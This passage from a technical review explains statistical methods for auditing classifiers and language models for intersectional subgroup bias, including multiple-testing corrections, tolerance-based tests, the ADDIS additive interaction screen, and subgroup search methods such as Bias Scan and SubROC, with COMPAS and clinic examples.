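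Drug trials fall in between. Using published data on trial costs, Viviano and colleagues calculated that a 5% significance level for one test should fall to 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, but never below 1.4%. In an audit, testing another subgroup in an existing dataset costs almost nothing. By this reasoning, an audit should use Bonferroni, provided that the person running the tests gains from each positive result. An outside critic looking for headlines may gain in this way, but a vendor testing its own model has the opposite incentive, and a strict correction would help it to report no failures.

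### Who bears the burden of proof

The "optimist" and "pessimist" of *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* can also judge all of a model's groups together. The optimist's null hypothesis is that every group meets the standard, and the pessimist's is that at least one group falls short. Both calculate the same interval for each group, its accuracy plus or minus 1.64 standard errors. The optimist rejects the model if any group's interval is entirely below the standard, and the pessimist accepts it only if every group's interval is entirely above the standard.

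The two tests can give very different results on the same data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* trained models to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. The models' accuracy was 94.4% for Native American men aged 25 to 45, but there were only six such men, so the interval ran from 79.1% to an impossible 109.8%. If the standard is 90%, this group passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. The highest standard that every group meets is 99.4% under the optimist's test and 79.1% under the pessimist's.

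If a small group has no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the pessimist needs an exact calculation instead.

Testing many groups also affects the two approaches differently. The optimist rejects the model if any group fails, so the chance of a false rejection grows with the number of groups, and the evaluator has to correct for it. The pessimist needs no correction to approve the model as a whole. If one group truly falls short, the model can pass only if that group's test is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Frane makes the same point about drugs that must succeed on every outcome to win approval. The drawback is that good models often fail. If a model serves ten groups well and each has an independent 80% chance of passing, the model will pass only 11% of the time. An evaluator who instead approves groups one by one does need a correction.

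The optimist's approach is appropriate for accusing a vendor, but passing the optimist's test isn't grounds for approval. An audit may find nothing because the subgroups are small or, as Roy and colleagues note, because the evaluator examined the wrong features.

### Testing against a stated tolerance

A null hypothesis of exact equality is rarely plausible. With a million messages in each group, failure rates of 2.0% and 2.1% would differ by a statistically significant amount, but few clinics would act on the difference. An evaluator can instead choose a tolerance in advance and flag a subgroup only if its disparity significantly exceeds that tolerance.

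*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The method gives every case in the subgroup equal weight, then finds the smallest change in the weights that would bring the disparity down to the tolerance. The more the weights have to change, the stronger the evidence that the true disparity exceeds the tolerance.

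Suppose the model misses 10 of 100 urgent messages from older non-native writers, the comparison rate is known to be 2%, and the clinic tolerates a gap of 5 points. The method lowers the weight of each missed message from 1% to 0.7% and raises the others slightly, which brings the failure rate down to 7%, the highest rate the clinic tolerates. The p-value is about 0.13, so the evaluator can't conclude that the gap exceeds 5 points, even though a test of exact equality would give a p-value of about 0.00002. With 100 failures in 1,000 messages, the p-value for the tolerance test would fall to about 0.0002.

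To test several subgroups, Tang and colleagues apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. They prove that this controls the share of flags that are false in large samples if the groups don't overlap and the comparison rate is known. They also simulated two groups 2,000 times in each of 16 settings, with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. The highest observed rate was 1.6%. The test was undemanding because both groups exceeded the tolerance in ten of the settings, which made false flags impossible. Only one setting had a group exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

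They then audited the COMPAS risk score, using a tolerance of 1 percentage point. They measured how often people labeled high-risk reoffended. The audit flagged Black men under 25 because the high-risk label was right more often for them than for white defendants, and women under 25 because it was right less often than average. The paper's abstract describes the first result as a higher "positive prediction rate", which would mean that the score labeled a larger share of these men high-risk, but the audit didn't test that.

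The paper also separately tests whether all disparities are zero, and it issues a "certificate of fairness" when the test doesn't reject that hypothesis. A certificate should require evidence of fairness, but this test assumes fairness unless the data show otherwise, so a vendor with very little data would be likely to get one.

### A strict test and a sensitive one

Later in 2026, Tang, Xie and Zhu's *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* proposed a strict test for proving a violation and two tests that were more sensitive for screening for possible ones. They simulated 1,000 cases in 26 separate groups of about 38 each. The tolerance was 0.25 on a scale where individual results had a standard deviation of 1. They ran each setting 100 times and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to every test. The table shows the results for data that followed a bell curve, including those of an ordinary t-test.

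| | Strict test | More sensitive screening test | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a false flag, no disparity in any group | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Audits with a false flag, every group exactly at the tolerance | 5% | 90% | 3% |
| Violations found, every group 0.20 above the tolerance | 12% | 46% | 9% |
| Violations found, every group 0.50 above the tolerance | 91% | 95% | 90% |

With only 100 runs, the 5% figure could easily be off by several percentage points. The strict test's advantage over the t-test was larger for skewed data. When every group was 0.10 above the tolerance, the strict test detected 60% of violations, compared with 28% for the t-test.

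Tang and colleagues don't claim that Benjamini–Hochberg controls false flags from the screening tests, and the table shows that it doesn't. This failure is partly due to one component of the score, which compares two random halves of the same group that differ only by chance. Before any correction for multiple tests, this component alone flags about 5% of groups whose disparities are well within the tolerance.

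The strict test, run at a looser significance level, would be a better screen than the more sensitive screening test. According to the paper's large-sample formulas, the screening test flags 12.6% of groups whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance. The strict test would flag the same share at a significance level of 12.6%, but it would detect a disparity two standard errors above the tolerance 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the screening test. It would also rarely flag groups well within the tolerance. When testing a whole list, the evaluator can use the strict test and allow a false discovery rate of 10% or 20%.

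In the paper's own analysis of COMPAS, the strict test showed at the 90% level that a high-risk label was right at least 2.5 points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. That is a violation with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 3. The calculation treats the observed rate for white defendants as exact, although it also comes from a sample, so the true margin is less certain than the test result implies.

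Some subgroups had much larger gaps. Among white women under 25, the label was right at least 15.4 points less often than average. But the paper did not correct its intervals for the number of subgroups. Before claiming publicly that COMPAS fails a particular subgroup, an evaluator would have to apply a family-wise correction such as Holm's.

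## Testing whether traits interact or only add up

Correcting for multiple tests limits false findings only if each test has the right null hypothesis. Many audits of language models report that traits interact when they have tested only whether the traits matter at all. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul et al., November 2026) measures how many false findings this mistake produces and proposes a different test.

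### How addition passes for interaction

The rule they criticize calls a combination of traits intersectional if its result is further from the average, or from a chosen reference group, than the result for each trait alone. As the clinic's rates showed earlier, this rule can wrongly label a combination intersectional when the effects of its traits only add up. The mistake is harder to notice when an audit measures several outcomes at once.

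Suppose a model rates people's anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects only add, a Muslim woman gets both increases, and the straight-line distance between her ratings and the Hindu man's is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, this counts as an interaction under the rule, even though the effects only add.

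Rahul and colleagues prove exactly when this happens. Draw each trait's effect as an arrow from the average, with length L for the longer arrow and s for the shorter one. If the effects only add, the rule flags the combination whenever the angle θ between the arrows satisfies:

cos θ > −s / 2L

That means any angle below 120° for arrows of equal length, and any angle below about 112° for lengths of 3 and 4, so traits are falsely flagged unless their effects are strongly opposed.

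The rule can also miss real interactions. Suppose the Muslim woman's ratings are 1.5 points away from the sum of the two effects. If this departure is in the same direction as the sum, her distance from the Hindu man grows from 5 to 6.5 points. If it is at a right angle to the sum, the distance grows only to 5.2. If being Muslim instead lowered anxiety by 4 points, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving her 1 point below the reference. A 1.5-point interaction would then put her at most 2.5 points away, which is less than 4, so the rule would not flag it.

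Rahul and colleagues list several recent audits that use the rule. One of them, *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), examined the explanations that language models write for science and engineering students. It added gender, income, caste and disability to the student's description one after another, and reported that the traits interact to produce larger gaps than their separate effects predict. But a gap that widens with each added trait doesn't by itself show interaction, because it would also widen if the effects only added up.

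### Why shuffling the labels tests the wrong hypothesis

Auditors often check such findings by shuffling the identity labels. After each shuffle, they recalculate how much each combination's distance exceeds that of its traits, which shows how large the excess can get by chance.

Shuffling breaks every link between identity and ratings, including the separate effects. In the example, the effects of 3 and 4 points both shrink to about zero, and so does the 1-point excess of the combination. The excess in the original data then looks too large to be chance, and the auditor reports an interaction. But the auditor has rejected only the hypothesis that identity makes no difference. The t-tests and rank tests in other audits have the same null hypothesis.

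### A test that keeps the separate effects

The replacement is the Additive Intersectional Screen (ADDIS). It starts with a linear regression that has a coefficient for every value of every trait and no product terms. The regression includes all the traits, not just the two under test. If income were left out, for example, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a subgroup that happened to contain many poor people.

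The evaluator then subtracts each person's predicted ratings from their actual ones and averages these residuals within each subgroup. The length of this average, taken as a vector across all outcomes, measures how far the subgroup departs from additivity. Interactions of equal size give the same length, whatever their direction.

This distance differs from the interaction relative to a reference group because the main effects absorb part of the interaction, as they do with MAIHDA's random term. If the clinic's four groups were equally large, the distance would be 0.75 points for each of them instead of 3. For the same reason, one unusual subgroup can lead ADDIS to flag others that share a trait with it.

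To find out how large the distances get by chance, the evaluator uses a method that David Freedman and David Lane published in 1983. The evaluator keeps everyone's predicted ratings, flips the sign of each person's residuals at random, and adds the two together. The separate effects remain because they are in the predictions, but an interaction does not. If an interaction raises the residuals of 100 people by 2 points each, about half of those increases become decreases, and they nearly cancel in the average. Rahul and colleagues create 2,000 such datasets and refit the regression on each.

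Smaller subgroups have noisier averages, which stray further from the prediction by chance. In this study, the largest subgroup was more than twenty times the size of the smallest. So the evaluator standardizes each distance by subtracting its typical value in the simulated datasets and dividing by its typical variation. As in the resampling method described earlier, the evaluator then flags a subgroup only if its standardized distance exceeds the largest standardized distance in 95% of the simulated datasets. The goal is to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%.

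Flipping signs assumes that people's residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Yes-or-no failures break the second assumption. In a group with a 10% failure rate, each failure has a residual of about +0.9 and each success about −0.1. ADDIS still controlled its error rate on simulated ratings that broke this assumption, but evaluators should test it on simulated data like their own before using it on rare failures.

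### Results on data with known interactions

To compare methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from three language models' real answers. They kept each trait's separate effect and removed all interactions, so flagging any of the 738 subgroups was a false discovery. They then planted interactions in some subgroups and counted how many each method found. The planted interactions copied a pattern from real answers, scaled to one standard deviation of the residuals.

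| Measure | Source of the null | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trait rule | Shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-trait rule | Flipped residuals | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from addition (ADDIS) | Flipped residuals | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

The wrong null hypothesis caused nearly all the false flags. Once the null kept the traits' separate effects, the single-trait rule produced hardly any. But the rule still missed two-thirds of the interactions, and only the new distance measure fixed that. The direction of an interaction also made a large difference. When the planted interaction was 0.4 standard deviations and at a right angle to the sum of the separate effects, the single-trait rule never found it, while ADDIS found it 53% of the time.

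The 8.7% rate is above the 5% target, but 150 datasets give only a rough estimate. In a more precise check with 500 datasets in each of 22 settings, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%.

The 84% probably overstates how well ADDIS performs, because the researchers planted a pattern that ADDIS itself had picked out. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. ADDIS also finds far fewer weak interactions. It found 38% of the same pattern when the interaction was half a standard deviation, and 4% when it was a fifth of a standard deviation.

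A simpler method did nearly as well. It fits a separate regression with a product term for each outcome, using standard errors that allow the noise to differ between subgroups. It raised a false flag in 9.3% of datasets and found 76% of the planted interactions. When the whole interaction was concentrated in one of up to 82 questions, this method found 97% of the affected subgroups and ADDIS found 53%, though about half of the regression's flags were wrong. The clinic has a single outcome, so an evaluator there gains little from measuring distance across many outcomes and could use the regression with a correction for multiple tests.

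### Ratings rounded to whole numbers

All the methods did worse when the researchers rounded the simulated answers to a questionnaire's four or five options, because rounding can itself create interactions. The planted interactions in this comparison were two standard deviations in size.

| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
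| ADDIS | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Single-trait rule with flipped residuals | 5% | 69% | 98% |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 2% |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 28% |
| Separate regressions | 99% | 59% | 20% |

PERMANOVA tests a whole pair of traits, such as age and religion, and can't identify the subgroup responsible, so its share of correct flags is very low. The corrected single-trait rule looks best here, but it finds little unless interactions are very large. When interactions were one standard deviation in size, it found 5% of them and ADDIS found 30%.

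The 20% figure excludes flags in the few subgroups, about three per dataset, where rounding alone creates an interaction large enough to detect. If those flags count as false, the figure is 40%. The researchers' preregistered plan, read literally, requires the higher figure, and they report both. They ran a control with the same rounded noise but exactly additive averages, and ADDIS raised a false flag in only 4.7% of those datasets. So the extra flags reflect real interactions in the rounded ratings, but those interactions needn't exist in what the ratings are meant to measure. Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming any single flag on such ratings with a statistical model designed for ordered categories.

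### An audit of 13 models

The audit used descriptions of 10,000 invented Indian people with six traits: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion, and caste or community. Each description placed the person in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as a queue for a ferry. Thirteen open models with up to 24 billion parameters rated each person on questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. A typical item was "This person is the life of the party."

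The researchers combined the answers into nine scores, such as extraversion and anxiety. On these scores, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups per model, or 3.0%. The single-trait rule with shuffled labels flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine subgroups appeared on both lists. On the individual answers, ADDIS flagged 7.5%. These percentages count only interactions strong enough to detect among 738 tests, so weaker ones may be more common.

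Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the subgroups but a third of the flags on the nine scores. ADDIS flagged queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people in all 13 models, and queer men in 12. These findings overlap. After the researchers added a term for queer transgender people to the regression, queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models.

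The effects on any one score were small. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model rated a queer transgender person 0.28 points lower than adding the two labels' separate effects would give. An interaction on the additive scale can therefore make a rating less negative, so it isn't a measure of harm.

### Changing two labels at a time

The main sample had little data on combinations of caste and class, and 47 of these combinations had too few people to test. To test the combination of Dalit and poor working class more directly, the researchers used the matched descriptions mentioned earlier, which they call counterfactual quartets. Each quartet describes one person in four versions that differ only in two labels, so subtracting the changes from each label alone from the change from both together gives the interaction for that person.

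| Labels changed | Typical size of the interaction | Models in which it exceeded the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | Benchmark |

The last row is the benchmark because the researchers expected little interaction between two such small changes. Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy and Brahmins at the top. Models tended to rate a poor Dalit as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than one would expect from the separate effects of the two labels. An evaluator who used only the main sample could easily have concluded that caste doesn't interact with class.

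Even with quartets, the wrong calculation can mistake effects that only add for an interaction. *HInter* (2025) describes a tool that reports hidden intersectional bias when changing two identity words together alters a model's answer but changing either word alone doesn't. This can happen when the effects only add. Suppose a message in the clinic scores 5 points above the pass mark for urgency, and each trait lowers its score by 3 points. The message passes with either trait alone and fails with both. Rahul and colleagues applied the tool's rule to their quartets, and it flagged all four pairs of changes in every model, including the benchmark. The rule is still useful for finding inputs on which a model fails, but it doesn't measure interaction.

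### How stable the findings are

When the researchers tested five of the models on 5,000 new invented people, only 52% of the flagged subgroups were significant again. The new sample was half the size, so real but weak interactions would be harder to detect. The strongest findings replicated. On the individual answers, all three combinations of gender identity and orientation described above were significant again in all five models.

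The direction of an interaction was less reliable than where it appeared. The researchers reworded every prompt in two ways and tested 12 models on each version. With the original wording, 7 of the 12 models gave queer transgender people a lower anxiety rating than adding the effects of the two traits would predict. That fell to 5 models with one new wording and 1 with the other. An audit that uses a single wording therefore can't establish whether two traits make each other's effects worse or partly cancel each other out.

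In all 13 models, the most influential scene affected individual answers more than the most influential identity label did. Leaving the scenes out of the regression raised the rate of false flags to as much as 23.5% in one model, although nearly all the flags in the real audit remained when the researchers included the scenes. An evaluator who uses templates should include them in the regression from the start.

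ADDIS tests interaction only on the additive scale, and a different scale could give a different list of subgroups. It also tests only pairs of traits. When the researchers planted a large three-way interaction, ADDIS flagged the pairs within it, so a flagged pair may depend on a third trait.

### Other audits that test interaction

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 test for interaction, and most find small or scattered effects. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between pairs of job applicants while varying one applicant's race, gender and age. They fitted linear regressions with product terms, which measure additive interaction. In the fully trained versions, 10 of the 40 interaction coefficients had p-values below 0.05, compared with about two expected by chance. None was larger than 4 percentage points, whereas being older lowered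 an applicant's chances by up to 13 points. The researchers didn't correct the p-values for multiple testing, so any single coefficient could be a false finding.

One of their results illustrates such an interaction. Among younger applicants, the model Ernie 4.5 favored Black men and white women over white men by about 3 points each. If these effects only added up, Black women would have had an advantage of about 6 points, but theirs was only about 2.

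Two smaller tests are hard to interpret. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports interactions between race and gender in résumé scores from two versions of Gemini, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.029. The tests were exploratory, and neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even three tests. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played job seekers reading advertisements with subtly exclusionary language. Race strongly affected their interest in the job, but there was no evidence that the effect of gender differed by race (p-values of 0.21 or more). The gender differences within each racial group were at most 0.16 points, so any interaction in the sample was also small.

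Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether hints about a user's race, gender and age interact in their effect on the share of recommended films that match a stereotype. Of 405 contrasts across five models, 12 were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and two of the models had none. In Llama 3, for example, hinting that a user was Black instead of white raised the share of racially stereotyped films by 26 points for women and 10 points for men.

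They also report that two hints together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate changes. This is weaker evidence of interaction than it seems, because they measured change as a distance, which can't be negative. Suppose any rewording of a conversation shifts the recommendations by 0.1, whatever the user's identity. Two hints with no effect of their own would then have separate changes that sum to 0.2, but both together would change the recommendations by only 0.1, which is 50% less. When Yan and colleagues tested for departures from addition in the share of stereotyped films, which can fall as well as rise, only 3 of 180 tests were significant.

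Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found a much more widespread departure from addition. They asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans would answer survey questions, and compared the predictions with real answers. They then tested whether each model's errors for a group such as Black Republicans were closer to the sum of its errors for Black people and for Republicans, or to its errors for just one of the two, whichever was closer. For GPT-4o-mini, the errors for a single trait were the better match 78.4% of the time.

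That percentage means little by itself, because choosing the better of two traits after seeing the result gives the single trait an advantage. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore made the same comparison on simulated errors. The single trait won 40.3% of the time when the errors were additive and 84.3% when the model ignored one trait completely. GPT-4o-mini was much closer to ignoring a trait, while real people's answers were close to additive.

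An interaction can therefore mean that a model ignores one of the traits, which is a different fault from making a disadvantage worse. If only age affected the clinic model's miss rate for writers who are both older and non-native, the model would miss 5% of that group's urgent messages. This is 2 points below the additive prediction of 7%, so the interaction would be negative.

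## Searching for subgroups nobody named in advance

The tests described so far need a list of subgroups, and an evaluator can list only the combinations that come to mind. A program can search far more. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) lets a subgroup include any non-empty set of values of each trait, such as everyone over 65 who speaks Spanish or Vietnamese. With four traits of five values each, there are (2^5 − 1)^4 = 923,521 such subgroups.

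### Why the same data can't confirm what a search finds

Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases in each of 200 separate subgroups, and an evaluator has 50 cases from each. The evaluator searches for the subgroup with the most failures and finds one with 12 out of 50, or 24%. If the evaluator had named this subgroup beforehand, the p-value would be 0.003. But with 200 subgroups, the chance that at least one has 12 or more failures is 47%, so the result is unremarkable. In 50 new cases from the same subgroup, the evaluator should expect only about 5 failures.

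Real disparities also look smaller on new data, because a search favors subgroups in which chance has exaggerated the problem. When Zhang and Neill checked their findings on a held-out half of a dataset, the model's errors were in the same direction as before but smaller.

An evaluator can guard against false discoveries by testing the subgroups found on new data, by repeating the whole search on simulated data that contain no disparity, or by calculating margins of error wide enough to hold for every subgroup at once.

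### Auditing as a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues search for subgroups by trying to predict a model's decisions from people's traits alone. If the traits help, the model must treat some group differently, and the rule that predicts the decisions also describes the group. Suppose a lender approves half of applicants, but only 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. Guessing "refused" for that group and "approved" for everyone else is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the same answer for everyone.

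Failures are usually too rare for this simple version to work, because "no failure" is almost always the best guess. The method therefore gives each case a weight. Among the clinic's 10,000 urgent messages, the overall failure rate is 2.53%, so each missed message adds 0.975 to a group's total and each correct one subtracts 0.025. This total is the number of failures in the group beyond the number expected at the overall rate, and a learning algorithm looks for the group with the highest total.

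| Group | Messages | Failures | Failures beyond the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older non-native writers | 100 | 10 | 7.5 |
| All older writers | 1,000 | 55 | 29.7 |
| Everyone older or non-native | 1,900 | 91 | 42.9 |

A search over single traits and pairs would return all older writers. If it also allowed groups defined by a weighted sum of traits, it would return everyone who is older or non-native. The total reflects the size-weighted difference described earlier, so the method finds large disparities but doesn't test for interaction.

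Kearns and colleagues calculate that, because of this weighting, the required sample grows only in proportion to the number of traits. Going from 10 yes-or-no traits to 20 raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to over a million but only roughly doubles the required sample.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can find the worst group in every dataset, even if each group is a simple combination of traits. Kearns and colleagues therefore use ordinary regression as a shortcut. An evaluator can check any group that the regression finds, but if it finds none, the model may still serve some group badly. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that even deciding whether such a group exists is hard. The paper also gives a method that can certify a model as fair if the data pass tests for a suitably regular distribution.

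Gohar and Cheng warn that researchers may search only for groups that algorithms can find efficiently, and so repeat the gerrymandering they want to prevent. But even a limited search can find problems that single-trait checks miss. In tests on four real datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) found that classifiers trained to be fair on each trait separately were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

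### Scanning for the highest score

Zhang and Neill's method, Bias Scan, checks a model that gives each case a probability, such as a 30% chance of reoffending. For each subgroup, it finds the factor q by which the predicted odds would have to change to fit the actual outcomes best. The score measures how much this change improves the fit:

score = (number of events) × ln q − sum over cases of ln(1 − p + q × p)

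Here p is the predicted probability for each case. An evaluator could also use the method on failures by letting p be the expected failure rate. The scan's results then depend on where the expected rate comes from. The clinic's 100 urgent messages from older non-native writers, with 10 failures, would get these scores.

| Expected failure rate | What a high score would indicate | Score |
|---|---|---|
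| 2.53%, the overall rate | A large disparity | 6.6 |
| 7%, if differences add | An excess over the additive prediction | 0.6 |
| 9.7%, if odds ratios multiply | An interaction on the odds scale | Below 0.01 |

In every row, the score measures the departure from expectation as a multiplicative change in the odds, and it rises with the size of the subgroup. If the expectation were the overall rate, all older writers together would score 13.5, so the scan would return them instead.

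The scan improves a subgroup one trait at a time. It keeps the subgroup's values for every trait except one, such as language, and finds the best set of languages. For any fixed q, the score is a sum of separate contributions from each language, so the best set contains exactly the languages that contribute a positive amount. Each language's contribution is positive over a single range of q. With ten languages, these ranges have at most 20 endpoints, which leaves at most 19 intervals to check instead of 1,023 sets of languages. The scan then moves to the next trait and continues until no change raises the score. It restarts from random subgroups because a single run can stop at a subgroup that isn't the best overall.

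To get a p-value, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes from the model's own predictions, so the predictions are correct by design. They run the whole search on each simulated dataset and record the highest score. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the highest score on the real data. Kearns and colleagues criticized Bias Scan because searching all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem. Repeating the search on simulated data accounts for this in the p-value, but it doesn't correct the exaggerated estimate of the disparity in the subgroup it finds.

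Zhang and Neill tested the scan on simulated data with four traits of six values each, and biased the predicted odds for 100 cases. They compared the scan with a lasso regression that searched the model's errors for combinations of traits, and set both methods to a 5% false alarm rate. When they spread the bias over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. When they put all the bias in one combination of two or three traits, the lasso detected it more often than the scan did.

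On real data, the scan can return subgroups with odd boundaries. Zhang and Neill adjusted COMPAS predictions for the number of prior offenses and then scanned for remaining errors. One subgroup it found was 202 women arrested for misdemeanors with risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The adjusted model predicted that 38% would reoffend, but only 21% did (p = 0.035). There is no obvious reason for the predictions to be wrong at a score of 6 but not at 5 or 7, so chance probably influenced which scores the scan included. The scan returned this subgroup even with its optional penalty for complicated subgroups.

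### Comparing a protected group with similar people

Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, adapted the method to look for bias against a chosen group. Their Conditional Bias Scan compares Black women with other women, for example, instead of with the whole population. It first estimates how the model treats people outside the protected group, giving more weight to those who resemble the group's members, and uses this to predict how the model would treat members if membership made no difference. It then scans for the subgroup whose treatment departs most from these predictions. For yes-or-no results, the score again measures a multiplicative change in the odds.

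Boxer and colleagues compute the p-value with a permutation test. They randomly reassign membership in the protected group many times, repeat the search each time, and, as in Bias Scan, compare the real score with the highest score from each search. The test covers every subgroup within one protected group, so an evaluator who scans for bias against several groups still needs a correction across those scans. Reassigning membership also breaks any link between the protected trait and the other traits, so the simulated datasets differ from the real one in more than the absence of bias. This could make the p-value less accurate.

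In COMPAS, the scan found a higher false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk) for Black men. The rate was 44% for Black men and 19% for other men, a gap of 25 points. For all Black defendants it was 42%, compared with 20% for everyone else, a gap of 22 points. The scan doesn't test whether the gap is larger for men than for women, so the finding is evidence of a large disparity but not of an interaction between race and sex.

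Boxer and colleagues also inserted biases into 100 partly simulated datasets and measured how much the subgroup found by each method overlapped with the true one. All four versions of their scan did better than GerryFair, the software for Kearns and colleagues' method, though GerryFair's auditor nearly matched them when the bias affected the whole protected group. The comparison puts GerryFair at some disadvantage, because its auditor was built to help train fairer models.

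Some versions also flagged a bias in accurate predictions. This happened when Boxer and colleagues made the outcome more common in one subgroup, because accurate predictions then produce different error rates. An evaluator who finds unequal false positive rates should check whether the outcome is more common in one subgroup before concluding that the predictions are wrong.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup

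Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate a bound on the disparity in every subgroup at once. An evaluator can then look through all the results and report any subgroup without invalidating its bound.

In each bootstrap sample, the evaluator calculates how far each subgroup's gap has moved from its original value and records the largest movement. The evaluator then uses these largest movements to set margins wide enough to cover all the subgroups together. Cherian and Candès rescale the movements by subgroup size so that small, noisy subgroups don't dominate. The margins then shrink as subgroups grow, much like ordinary confidence intervals.

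In the earlier example, the worst of 200 subgroups had 12 failures in 50 cases. An ordinary 95% lower bound on its failure rate would be about 14%, above the true rate of 10%. A simple correction for 200 subgroups lowers the bound to about 3%. Like other resampling methods, the bootstrap can give narrower margins than this correction when subgroups overlap.

Cherian and Candès illustrate the method with a model that predicts ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They used 4,000 simulated cases with one numerical trait from 0 to 5 and checked 1,275 intervals of that trait. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

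The guarantee holds in large samples. Another simulation measured how often all of the 90% bounds on a model's error were correct, and how many of the intervals with an error below 0.5 the bounds could identify.

| Cases | All bounds correct (target 90%) | Low-error intervals identified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 15% |
| 400 | 84.5% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 88% | 74% |

With small samples, then, the bounds fail more often than they should and still identify few of the intervals.

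Bounds for every subgroup are strict enough to certify that a model performs adequately. To flag problems, Cherian and Candès instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They prove that it controls the false discovery rate in large samples, even when subgroups overlap, if the outcome is yes-or-no and the evaluator knows the comparison rate. In simulated audits of income predictions, the false discovery rate was at most 4.5% in the results for 100 cases, below the 10% limit they set.

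They then searched COMPAS for combinations of race, sex and age with false positive rates at least 5 points above average. The audit flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. Age alone could explain most of this pattern. Both the bounds and the flags measure disparities as differences, and neither tests whether traits interact.

### Searching one part of the data and testing on another

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) looks for subgroups in which a model ranks cases poorly. Its main measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A subgroup's disparity is the overall AUC minus the subgroup's AUC, so the method works on the difference scale.

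They divide each dataset into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for subgroups, testing them and evaluating the results. The search covers combinations of up to four conditions. For each subgroup, the program calculates the worst score that any narrower subgroup within it could have. If that score wouldn't make the list of the worst subgroups found so far, the program skips all those narrower subgroups. With one of the measures, skipping them cut a search on credit data from about 75 minutes to less than 10 seconds.

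The full method favors larger subgroups with a balance of positive and negative cases. It also subtracts the highest score of any broader subgroup, so a combination of traits ranks highly only if the model performs worse on it than on each of its traits separately. As with the single-trait rule that Rahul and colleagues criticized, a high rank is not evidence of interaction.

To test a subgroup, Siegl and colleagues draw 1,000 random sets of cases from the testing part, each with the same size and balance as the subgroup. The p-value is the share of these sets on which the model does at least as badly as on the subgroup. They then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction across the subgroups the search returned (up to 100). The table compares this method with a basic search that ignores size and balance.

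| Dataset | Total cases | Basic search: significant among the top 5 | Full method: significant among all returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 1 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 0 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 0 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 0 | 0 of 41 |

In the basic search of the Adult data, the top five subgroups averaged 27 cases and their AUC was 0.92 lower than the overall AUC, but none passed the significance test. The full method's top five averaged 6,492 cases, with an AUC only 0.06 lower. Many of the 77 significant subgroups overlap, so they don't represent 77 separate problems.

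A thousand random sets aren't enough when only a few subgroups are significant. With a second measure on the Bank data, for example, 2 of 100 subgroups were significant. The correction requires both to have p-values below 0.0002, but finding no equally bad set among 1,000 can't establish a p-value that small.

Siegl and colleagues also reversed the model's predictions for one subgroup of 54 cases in the Adult data. When the full method used the AUC, it placed subgroups closely matching this one at the top of its list. The basic search missed them, as did the full method with the two other measures. The test covered only one subgroup with an extreme fault, so it gives little idea of how often the method would find milder faults.

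### Splitting the data or covering every subgroup

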